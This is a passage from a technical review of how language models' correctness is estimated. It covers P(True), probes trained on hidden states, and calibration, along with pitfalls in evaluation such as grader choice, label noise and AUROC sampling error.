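Calibration was worse after instruction tuning in all six models. The chat template made it worse in three of them and better in the other three. The small Gemma model rated almost every option as true, since its ECE was close to the 0.75 that would result from a P(True) of 1 for every option.

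The low ECEs of base models can also be misleading. The base version of the small Gemma model has an ECE of 0.02, but its Brier score of 0.188 is almost exactly what a constant score of 0.25 would get. Its P(True) may have been well calibrated while barely distinguishing right options from wrong ones. The base version of the large Llama model did much better than a constant, with a Brier score of 0.099.

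*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly blames benchmarks. Most score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for them reward confident guesses.

The position of an answer in the conversation also affects its score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers in either the assistant's reply or the user's message. On MMLU, placing the answer in the assistant's reply raised P(True) by an average of 0.16 and ECE by 0.10. For GPT-5.2, both rose by 0.08. The test covered all four options, including ones the model would not have chosen, so placement alone was enough to raise the score.

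The study's proposed fix is to quote the model's answer in a user message before asking about it. This is close to the original method, whose prompt presented the sample as a "proposed answer" with no sign of who wrote it. The study measured ECE, Brier scores and average confidence, which don't show how much the change helps with ranking.

Results for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, vary by developer. Müller and colleagues measured the probabilities that models gave to answer letters in multiple-choice tests. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter whatever the question, though Mistral's models were a notable exception. The reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral also put nearly all the probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out and were about as well calibrated as base models,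 or better. The researchers suggest that differences in training are the likely cause, but they could not test this without access to the developers' training set-ups. In a separate test on long scientific answers, they compared P(True) with three other confidence scores, and only the agreement between sampled answers was consistently well calibrated.

Once a reasoning model has settled on an answer, its probabilities at the end of reasoning may be too extreme to use. On two of its datasets, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) therefore interrupted Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model 95% of the way through their reasoning and asked for a one-token answer. Asking the True/False question at a similar point might help P(True), but the study used answer options instead of that question.

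The closest recent test of the temperature correction is *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which asked models yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Raising the temperature lowered both ECE and the Brier score for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had a lower ECE to begin with, changed less. AUROC barely changed for either model. Raising the temperature can therefore still improve a current model's calibration, but the temperature has to be fitted to each model. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature could not correct. It is still an open question whether that has happened to P(True) in today's reasoning models.

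### Can a model check its own answers?

The argument for P(True) is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. For example, checking that two primes are the factors of a number takes one multiplication, while finding them may take many steps. Similarly, people often recognise a name they could not recall. A language model only has to choose between two labels to check an answer, whereas to produce one it has to find the right sequence of tokens among a vast number of possible sequences.

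Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this on 150 invented facts that no model could have seen before, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact in different words, trained eight open models on the sentences, and regularly tested whether each model could answer a question about the fact, accept the right answer and reject a wrong one. The models learned to check the facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly. A model can therefore be at a stage where it gives a wrong answer but can reject it, and P(True) could catch those errors.

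Self-evaluation also seems to need little extra training. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) found that two small base models could already largely predict how an outside judge would score their open-ended answers, and training on 160 examples improved the calibration of these predictions. The judges were also language models, so the result doesn't establish that the models can tell whether their answers are true.

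The main objection to P(True) is that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to check its answer. Davidson and colleagues found that a model with too little training data on a fact could neither produce nor check it. They saw a similar pattern when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Both abilities were generally weaker for older events and for topics with less coverage, and the models were not reliable at both for lottery numbers in any year. P(True) is therefore likely to be least useful on obscure facts, where a warning about a wrong answer would be most valuable.

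After training on an updated answer to a question, models gave the new answer but judged both the old and new answers true, because the training data included no statement that the old one no longer held. The updated models had almost stopped giving the old answer themselves, so this matters most when the answer being checked comes from an outdated document or another model.

The researchers supplied the wrong answers in these experiments. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject, because it gave them enough probability to generate them. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from smaller models were easier to judge than answers from larger ones, regardless of the judging model's size. They suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to the boundary between answers it would accept and answers it would reject. The difficulty can be severe. *Calibrated Confidence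 Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) on questions about tables.

A model that solves more problems is not always better at judging its solutions. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Qwen model solved 89.6% of one set of mathematics problems and a Llama model solved 63.9%. The Llama model nevertheless had slightly higher self-evaluation accuracy, at 60.6% against 58.1%. The paper concludes that the two abilities are largely independent. However, the models were judging different solutions, and the Qwen model's errors may have been harder to spot.

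A good AUROC does not prove that the model checked the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a score based only on the difficulty of the question, and it had an AUROC of 0.83 because models answer easy questions correctly more often. P(True) could partly work this way, giving high scores to any answer proposed for an easy question. The MMLU results suggest a related weakness. Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. When the answers were placed in the assistant's reply, the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% across P(True) and two kinds of stated confidence.

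If P(True) is nearly the same for two incompatible answers to the same question, it is responding to the question and not to the answer. This test needs no graded answers. Xia and colleagues built a measure on this idea, using answers sampled from the model itself, and found that most of the ten confidence methods they tested were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

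## Training a probe to predict correctness

P(True) relies on the model's own verdict on an answer. A correctness probe instead learns from graded answers which internal signals accompany right and wrong ones. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early example by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), a small network that used a model's hidden states to distinguish true statements from false ones, with an average accuracy between 71% and 83%. Predicting whether a model's own answers are correct takes six steps:

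1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Have the model answer each question, and grade the answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position for each answer.
4. Fit a classifier that turns the hidden state into a probability, using part of the data.
5. Measure the classifier's AUROC on questions held out from the fitting.
6. Use further held-out answers to calibrate the output.

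The simplest classifier is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds the results. Adding b gives z, which the function σ converts to p, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose h has only two entries, 1 and 2, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and b is 0.2. Then z = 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7 and p = 0.67.

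Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy loss. The loss for one answer is −ln p if the answer is correct and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. In the example, the loss is 0.40 if the answer is correct and 1.10 if it is wrong.

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed these steps with about 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets. The models answered by greedy decoding. Another language model graded the short answers, and the choice of grader affects the labels and therefore the probe. The team trained on 80% of the answers and tested on the rest, with the same share of correct answers in both parts. They standardized each input using the training mean and standard deviation so that inputs with large values didn't dominate. They stopped training when the AUROC on validation data had not improved for 20 passes through the training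 data.

The held-out data matter because hidden states are so long. With 2,048 numbers per answer and a few hundred answers, a linear classifier can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) limits this by compressing the 2,048 numbers to 16 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The study splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn, recomputing the standardisation and the compression from the other four. Multiple answers to the same question should all go in the same part, because otherwise the probe can do well by recognising questions from training.

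### P(IK), embedding regression and other inputs

P(IK) is a more expensive design, because it changes the language model itself. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output, called a value head, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The total loss for that question is

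−20 × ln p − 10 × ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 20/30. The copies therefore train the output towards the share of samples that are correct. The researchers applied the loss only at the last token of the question. They also tried training the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

The share of correct samples does not always measure knowledge. In an example the team credits to Owain Evans, a model that is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and names a random integer in that range would be right about 75% of the time.

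Farquhar and colleagues based embedding regression on P(IK) but left the language model unchanged. They trained a logistic regression on its final hidden state to predict whether the model would answer correctly. This is simpler than fine-tuning, and easier to reproduce because the result depends less on the random seed. It also adds only one weighted sum to the model's ordinary computation. Fine-tuning can reshape the hidden states to make correctness easier to predict, but it also changes the weights that produced the graded answers, so an operator would probably have to keep the original model for answering and run the fine-tuned copy beside it.

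Hidden states are not the only possible input. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which compute how much the current token draws on each earlier one. The lookback ratio compares the average attention a head gives to the prompt with the average it gives to the answer so far:

lookback ratio = attention to prompt ÷ (attention to prompt + attention to answer)

If the averages are 0.02 and 0.06, the ratio is 0.25. Averaging the ratio over the answer's tokens leaves one number per head, so a model with 36 layers of 32 heads gives the probe 1,152 inputs. Another option is to use the ten largest next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer. A third option, which Srey and colleagues call internal variance, has three inputs: two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the mean token entropy.

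The table gives their results for linear probes, averaged over seven datasets and five models, with training and test questions from the same dataset.

| Input to the probe | AUROC (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over answer tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.82 | 0.22 |
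| Hidden states from every layer, averaged over answer tokens | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Ten largest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.19 |

The top four inputs have scores too close to rank reliably. Each test set had roughly 200 answers, and if half of them were wrong, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.82 would be about 0.03. Averaging over many datasets and models reduces this error, but a difference of 0.01 is still a weak reason to prefer one input over another. The gap between these four and the last two is more substantial.

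### Reading the hidden state before or after the answer

A probe can use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so the system can run a search or switch to a stronger model before generating an answer.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on a model's hidden state predicted whether its first attempt at a programming task would pass, with an average AUROC of 0.88 over 50 random splits of 444 tasks. Prompt length alone reached 0.66, so length explains only part of the result. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) also trained linear probes on hidden states from before the answer, in three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probes predicted correctness better than the confidence that the models stated in words.

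P(IK) can rise when the prompt contains information that the model lacks. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

A probe that reads only the prompt cannot predict which answer the model will sample. If the model is right 60% of the time on a question, its right and wrong answers to that question all get the same score. This limits even a probe that exactly predicts the model's chance of being right on each question. Suppose that chance is 90% on half the questions and 50% on the other half. The probe's AUROC on single sampled answers is then only 0.74, because many pairs of right and wrong answers have tied scores.

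A probe trained on questions may also learn which ones are hard for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of roughly equal ability but different pre-training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so P(IK) seems to include some information specific to the model.

A hidden state taken after the answer can reflect both the question and the words the model chose, so a probe trained on it can, in principle, give different scores to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Like P(True), the probe may still rely mostly on the difficulty of the question. One can test this by sampling several answers per question and computing the AUROC only over pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. A probe that depends only on the question gets an AUROC of 0.5.

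With reasoning models, a probe can also be applied partway through the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Among the 412 responses that had not stated an answer after 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe applied at that point predicted the eventual answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.76. Only 45 of those answers were wrong, so the AUROC could easily be off by several hundredths. The study also found a signal that separated two answers to the same question, which a probe on the prompt alone could not do.

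### Choosing the layer and token position

Evidence on the best layer is mixed. Srey and colleagues found that the last layer did about as well as an average over all layers, and that giving the probe every layer separately didn't help. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier study that got its best results from an ensemble of probes covering all layers. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, found that middle layers were best or nearly best. They suggest that early layers are closer to the wording and that very late ones depend more on how the particular model produces its output. But they tested features designed to work across models, so the result may not hold for an ordinary probe.

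The safest approach is to train a probe at every layer and choose among them using validation data. Choosing the layer by its test score would inflate the reported AUROC. If 29 layers were equally good and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.03, the best one would look about 0.06 better than it was. Testing every layer on the same answers makes the real inflation smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

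The last token is an obvious place to apply a probe when the answer is one word, but in a longer answer the part that decides correctness may come much earlier. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) uses a language model to extract the exact answer from the response, then finds that answer's tokens with a text search. The study considers four positions: the token before the exact answer, its first and last tokens, and the token after it. In "The drug was approved in 2021, after two trials", these would be "in", the first and last tokens of "2021", and the comma.

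Token position may matter less than this effort implies. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which studied 12 models, compared the last token of the response, the token before the exact answer and the last token of that answer. It also took activations from two components of each layer. The trends were consistent across all these choices.

The prompt also affects how well a probe works, because it changes what the model writes before and around the answer. Srey and colleagues compared direct answers, one sentence of reasoning followed by an answer, and long step-by-step reasoning. Probes were generally weakest with one sentence of reasoning, although the models were no less accurate. Long reasoning restored part of the probes' performance. The researchers recommend direct answers by default, but the best choice depends on the task. On a set of mathematics problems, reasoning made a Gemma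 model more accurate and its errors easier to detect.

### Classifier size and the number of labels

A larger classifier can learn patterns that a weighted sum cannot. Srey and colleagues compared linear probes with a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 32 units. The larger classifiers improved predictions from some weak inputs, particularly those with only one or a few numbers, but made little difference with hidden states and attention features.

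This makes sense for a single number such as entropy. A linear probe can only rescale it or reverse its order, so the AUROC stays the same or becomes 1 minus its old value. A non-linear classifier could learn, for example, that both very low and very high values accompany wrong answers. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe already has many directions to choose from.

Larger classifiers also have more parameters to fit. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the linear probe has 4,097 parameters and the MLP has 131,137. When both were trained on 128 labelled claims from biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the MLP had an AUROC of 0.74 on other claims from the same set and the linear probe had 0.72. Both figures have a standard error of about 0.02, so the MLP had no clear advantage. On eight other sets of claims, the MLP averaged 0.57 and the linear probe 0.61, so linear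 probes are a sensible default.

A useful probe does not need many labels. Srey and colleagues varied the number of graded answers used to train probes for Qwen3-8B and found that the average AUROC reached a useful level at about 128 to 256 answers. Probes trained on strong inputs, such as the last hidden state, did well with few examples and improved only modestly beyond that range.

The linear probe needed more labels for the biographies. Its AUROC was 0.65 with 64 labelled claims, 0.72 with 128 and 0.78 with 256, where it was still rising. Labelling 128 to 256 claims is a reasonable start, but plotting AUROC against the number of labels helps in deciding when to stop.

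A probe needs enough wrong answers among its labels, as well as enough labels in total. About 95% of a Gemma model's claims about books were correct, so 256 random claims would include only about 12 wrong ones, very few for learning what errors have in common. P(IK) reduces the randomness in each label by sampling 30 answers per question, but someone then has to grade 30 times as many answers.

### Turning the score into a probability

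The output of σ lies between 0 and 1 but is not necessarily a trustworthy probability. The probe on the last hidden state had a good AUROC of 0.82 but a poor ECE of 0.22. Srey and colleagues computed ECE with ten bins of equal width. With about 200 test answers spread evenly over the bins, a perfectly calibrated probe would get an ECE of about 0.07 by chance, so noise alone is unlikely to explain 0.22.

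Overfitting is a likely cause of overconfidence in a probe. If a linear probe can separate the right and wrong training answers perfectly, doubling all its weights reduces the loss further, because it pushes every probability closer to 0 or 1. Without a limit on their size, the weights keep growing. The probe then gives probabilities near 0 or 1 for new answers too, including some it gets wrong. Stopping when the validation AUROC is highest does not prevent this, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

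Trained probes can be well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues' largest P(IK) classifiers were very well calibrated on held-out trivia questions, though they were trained with soft labels on a large dataset.

The usual fix is temperature or Platt scaling, as for P(True), but applied to z, the probe's output before σ. Platt scaling gives

p′ = σ(a × z + c)

and temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and c = 0. One chooses T, or a and c, to minimise the same cross-entropy loss as before on graded answers that played no part in training, while keeping w and b fixed.

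With Platt scaling, at the best value of c, the average corrected probability on the calibration set equals the share of answers in that set that are correct. Temperature scaling does not guarantee this. Both methods need calibration data that represents the questions users ask. If the model gets 80% of the calibration questions right but only 40% of users' questions, the corrected scores will probably be too high.

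Setting aside some of the 256 labels for calibration leaves fewer for training. Cross-validation avoids this by splitting the answers into five parts, scoring each part with a probe trained on the other four, and fitting the correction to all the scores. A final probe can then train on every label. This assumes that its scores have a similar scale to those of the five earlier probes.

### A probe works on one model

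Training fits a probe's weights to the hidden states of a particular model. Deng and colleagues ran a pilot on versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 with about 8 billion parameters. These models' hidden states have the same length, so a probe trained on one model can run on another without modification. The team pooled up to 1,000 examples from each of seven benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, code and tool use. They trained three existing kinds of detector on 20% of the examples and tested them on the rest.

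All three detectors had a high AUROC on the model that supplied their training data but were close to chance on the other two. A difference in topic cannot explain the failure, because the examples came from the same pool. In another test on five pairs of models, a small network trained on one model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 when tested on the other's.

One reason is that the order of the entries in a hidden state is arbitrary. If a second model stored the same information in reverse order, the probe would multiply each entry by the wrong weight. Reversing the weights would fix that, but real models differ by more than the order of their entries. Reordering the entries would not change which examples are nearest neighbours, yet when Deng and colleagues compared each example's ten nearest neighbours in different models' hidden states, only 3% to 11% matched.

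The researchers raised the AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.67 across models by combining the hidden states at different tokens according to how far apart they were. But perplexity reached about 0.63 and semantic entropy about 0.75 on the same task, and neither needs a trained detector.

Probes may transfer more easily between closely related models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. Without retraining, the probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, except those about code and language. They classified text and did not predict whether an answer was correct, so it is unclear whether correctness probes would transfer as well.

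A probe can assess one model's answers by reading another model's hidden states, provided it was trained on that second model. Srey and colleagues passed claims written by Qwen3-8B through a second model, called a surrogate, and trained probes on the surrogate's hidden states. On claims from the same set of biographies, the AUROC was 0.75 with either a smaller Qwen model or a Gemma model as the surrogate, compared with 0.78 for Qwen3-8B's own hidden states. An operator could therefore use an open model's hidden states to train a probe for a commercial model that exposes only its text.

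## Setting up a fair comparison

A comparison of entropy, P(True) and a probe is fair when only the scoring method differs. The model answers each question once, a grader marks that answer right or wrong, and every detector scores the same answer. If P(True) were computed for a different answer from the one graded, a correct score would count as an error whenever one answer was right and the other wrong. The prompt and decoding settings should also match, because they affect how many answers are wrong and how hard the wrong ones are to detect.

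Researchers also have to decide how to label refusals such as "I don't know". *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) counts them as wrong answers. This can raise a detector's score merely for recognizing refusals. Suppose 50 of 200 wrong answers are refusals, and a detector gives all 50 the lowest confidence but ranks everything else at random. Its AUROC is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, although it cannot tell a true statement from a false one. Reporting the AUROC with and without refusals would reveal the problem.

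### Splits and labels

The graded answers go into three sets, with no question in more than one:

- The training set fits the probe and supplies the graded examples for P(True).
- The calibration set fits the temperature or Platt correction for each score.
- The test set produces the reported results and has no other use.

A reasonable split of 1,000 graded answers would be 400 for training, 200 for calibration and 400 for testing. Choices such as the probe's layer, the wording of the P(True) prompt and the sampling temperature should be made on the training set, for example by cross-validation.

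Giving each method equal access to labels is harder. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, the hidden-state classifier used 400 labels per dataset, P(True) used up to 20 and semantic entropy used none. That comparison is informative for someone who has no labels and is deciding whether to collect some. But someone who already has 400 could also use them to pick a better prompt for P(True) or a better temperature for entropy. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of labels, such as 0, 20 or 400, and use them as well as possible for each.

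Methods that need no training can still benefit from labels. For their test on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues chose the language-inference model that gave semantic entropy the highest AUROC on training data.

### Whole answers or single claims

A short answer is either right or wrong, but a paragraph usually contains both true and false claims. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write 21 short biographies and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. If each biography has seven claims and each claim is independently true 70% of the time, only 8% of biographies (0.7⁷) are entirely true. Real errors probably cluster more than this assumes, but labelling whole biographies would still mark most of them wrong, without showing which claims are false.

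Scoring claims takes more computation. For each claim, the team had a language model write six questions that the claim might answer, then sampled three new answers to each. For each question, they computed the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, then averaged the six results. This requires 18 extra answers per claim, or about 130 per biography. Poorly targeted questions were the main source of errors in the procedure.

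All detectors have to score the same unit. An entropy computed over whole biographies gives every claim in a biography the same score, so it is at a disadvantage against a probe that scores each claim separately. Claims from the same text also tend to be right or wrong together, so 150 claims from 21 biographies carry less information than 150 unrelated answers.

### How grading can decide the winner

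Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that Lin (2004) designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps, and computes

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

An answer counts as correct if its F1 reaches a threshold, such as 0.3. Suppose the reference answer to "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" is "Mary Shelley". The answer "The novel Frankenstein was written by the English author Mary Shelley in 1818" has 13 words and shares two with the reference, so its F1 is 4/15, or 0.27, and it counts as wrong. "Mary Wollstonecraft", the name of Shelley's mother, shares one word with the reference, so its F1 is 2/4, or 0.50, and it counts as correct.

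Janiak and colleagues measured how much this matters by grading the same answers twice. Llama 3.1 (8B) and a Mistral model (7B) answered about 11,600 questions from three datasets. One set of labels came from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3. The other came from GPT-4o mini, which compared each answer with the reference, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. They then computed the AUROC of six detectors that need no training. The table gives Llama's averages over the three datasets for prompts without example answers. The last three detectors measure the spread of hidden states in different ways.

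| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Naive entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 |

When judge labels replace ROUGE-L labels, effective rank falls from first to fourth and semantic entropy rises from third to first. The largest single change is for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, where the AUROC falls from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31%. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower figure.

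Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers to check whether ROUGE-L or the judge was more reliable. The human consensus agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" verdicts and 74% of the judge's. Each caught 96% of the answers that the humans considered wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE-L probably does better on ordinary answers.

Length explains much of the change in ranking. Almost any answer of more than 100 tokens fell below the ROUGE-L threshold, whether or not it was true. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and effective rank's was 0.76 and 0.80. A score that rises with length therefore predicts ROUGE-L's labels well, even if it is unrelated to truth. When the team repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four more times, leaving the facts unchanged, the AUROC on NQ-Open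 rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Showing the model five example answers in the prompt reduced the problem, probably because its answers became closer in format to the references. With these examples, effective rank had an AUROC of 0.707 for Llama with ROUGE-L labels and 0.678 with judge labels. The problem remained for Mistral, where perplexity had an AUROC of 0.806 with one grader and 0.645 with the other.

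*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) combined seven grading methods with eight detection methods, four datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. The ranking of the detection methods changed with the grading method. Four people then graded each of 450 answers. A judge model with 72 billion parameters and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, agreed best with the human grades. Most measures of word overlap or embedding similarity agreed poorly.

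The choice of ROUGE threshold was part of the problem, because a badly chosen one gives nearly every answer the same label. Published studies have used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and the best value varied with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were. ROUGE-L recall, which divides the shared words by the length of the reference alone, doesn't penalise long answers, but a model can score well on it by listing several answers that include the right one.

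The two studies differ on how useful length is as a detector. In the tests by Santilli and colleagues, length did well when overlap measures supplied the correctness labels and came last when the judge did. Janiak and colleagues found length competitive even with judge labels. Their best length score for Llama, the standard deviation of length over ten samples, had an AUROC of 0.751, against 0.773 for semantic entropy. The length of a single answer scored only 0.671 for Llama, the lowest of the eight scores compared, but for Mistral it scored 0.693 and beat both perplexity and naive entropy. Different answer formats may explain the rest of the disagreement, since Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary.

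### Grading the training answers

Grading affects a probe twice, because the labels are used both to train it and to test it. Srey and colleagues isolated the effect on training by changing the training labels while keeping the test labels fixed. They used answers from Qwen3-8B on three question-answering datasets. Probes trained on labels from a judge model consistently had a higher AUROC than those trained on ROUGE or AlignScore labels, across many kinds of input.

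The test labels also came from the judge, which gives judge-trained probes an advantage if they learn the judge's peculiarities. However, the judge made few errors for them to learn. The table compares each grader with one person's grades on 100 answers per dataset. Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Grader | TriviaQA: kappa (agreement) | SciQ: kappa (agreement) | PopQA: kappa (agreement) |
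|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 (85%) | 0.23 (55%) | 0.76 (95%) |
| AlignScore | 0.73 (87%) | 0.22 (60%) | 0.76 (95%) |
| Judge model | 0.96 (98%) | 0.82 (94%) | 0.88 (97%) |

AlignScore did well in the study by Santilli and colleagues but far worse on SciQ, a set of science questions. A grader that works on one dataset therefore needs to be checked again on the next.

When Srey and colleagues moved from short answers to claims in longer texts, their usual judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked every claim in a sample about books as true. Its kappa was 0, so they switched to GPT-5.4 mini. Raw agreement can hide such a failure. If 90% of the claims are true, a judge that marks every claim true agrees with a human 90% of the time.

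Grading rules can also differ between datasets. Srey and colleagues had the judge check one set of biographies against reference texts, but gave it no reference texts for a second set. It marked 33% of Qwen3-8B's claims as correct in the first set and 67% in the second. The two sets covered different people, so the rules may not explain the whole gap, but a probe trained on one set and tested on the other is still tested under different grading rules as well as on different questions.

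The judge should also be a different model from the one under test. If the same model produces P(True) and grades the answers, it may accept the same wrong answer both times, and a high P(True) on that answer then counts as a success. Santilli and colleagues raise this concern for any method that shares a model with the grader, but they expect the effect to be limited when the judge rarely errs.

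### Random grading errors

Some grading errors have nothing to do with the detectors' scores. Santilli and colleagues derive their effect, and the result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

where p is the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and q is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Suppose half the answers are correct and the grader flips 10% of the labels at random. Then p and q are both 0.9, and a true AUROC of 0.80 comes out as

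0.5 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.74

The errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion. A true AUROC of 0.70 is measured as 0.66, and a gap of 0.10 between two detectors shrinks to 0.08, but their order stays the same.

Grading errors lower the measured AUROC more when the classes are unbalanced. If the model is right 90% of the time and grading flips 10% of the labels, 9% of all answers are correct but marked wrong, and another 9% are wrong and marked wrong. Half the answers marked wrong are then correct, so q is 0.5, p is about 0.99, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.65. With imperfect grading, the measured AUROC therefore depends on the base rate, even though the true AUROC does not. A detector could appear to get worse on a new subject because the model answers more questions correctly there.

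### Grading errors tied to length

Grading errors that depend on answer length can change how the methods rank. Suppose there are 200 correct and 200 wrong answers, and half of each group is long and half short. Length doesn't predict correctness here, so a score that ranks short answers above long ones has a true AUROC of 0.50. If the grader marks 40 of the 100 long correct answers as wrong, 10% of all labels are again wrong.

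Now 100 short and 60 long answers are marked correct, and 100 short and 140 long answers are marked wrong. The length score's measured AUROC rises to 0.60, while a good detector whose scores are unrelated to length falls from a true AUROC of 0.80 to a measured 0.75. The gap between them halves, from 0.30 to 0.15. A mediocre detector that also favoured short answers could score higher than a better one.

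A larger sample does not reduce this bias. Length is one possible cause, but Santilli and colleagues point out that unusual words in an answer could also both raise its uncertainty score and reduce its overlap with the reference.

### Sampling noise

Even with perfect grading, the AUROC depends on which questions happen to be in the test set. For n correct and n wrong answers and an AUROC of A, a standard approximation is

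SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] ÷ n²

where Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A). With 200 of each and an AUROC of 0.70, the standard error is 0.026, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.75. Getting the standard error down to 0.01 would take about 2,700 answers. If only 40 of 400 answers were wrong, it would be roughly 0.04 to 0.05.

For two detectors tested on separate sets of 400 answers, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.037. On the same answers it is usually smaller, because an unlucky draw of questions tends to affect both. The paired bootstrap takes advantage of this:

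1. Draw 400 questions from the test set at random, allowing repeats.
2. Compute both AUROCs on the drawn questions and take the difference.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

If a question has several answers, or a text several claims, they should stay together in the draw.

Farquhar and colleagues reported average scores without standard errors. They argued that the spread of results depends more on the chosen models and datasets than on the method, and that consistent results across datasets are better evidence. This is reasonable for averages over 30 combinations of model and dataset, but anyone choosing a detector for one subject still needs the confidence interval for that subject.

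### Cost and access

A small gain in AUROC may not justify ten times the computation. A model makes one forward pass through all its layers for each token it writes. An answer of 25 tokens therefore takes about 25 passes, and sampling ten more answers of that length takes about 250 more.

The table shows what each detector needs for a short answer, beyond generating the answer itself. It assumes ten samples, as in Farquhar and colleagues' study. Grouping ten answers by meaning takes 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison takes two entailment checks.

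| Detector | Extra samples | Other work per question | Graded answers | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0 | None | 0 | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Length-normalised log-probability | 0 | None | 0 | Probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| Naive entropy | 10 | None | 0 | Probabilities of the sampled tokens |
| Semantic entropy, standard | 10 | 18 to 90 entailment checks | 0 | Probabilities of the sampled tokens |
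| Semantic entropy, discrete | 10 | 18 to 90 entailment checks | 0 | Text only |
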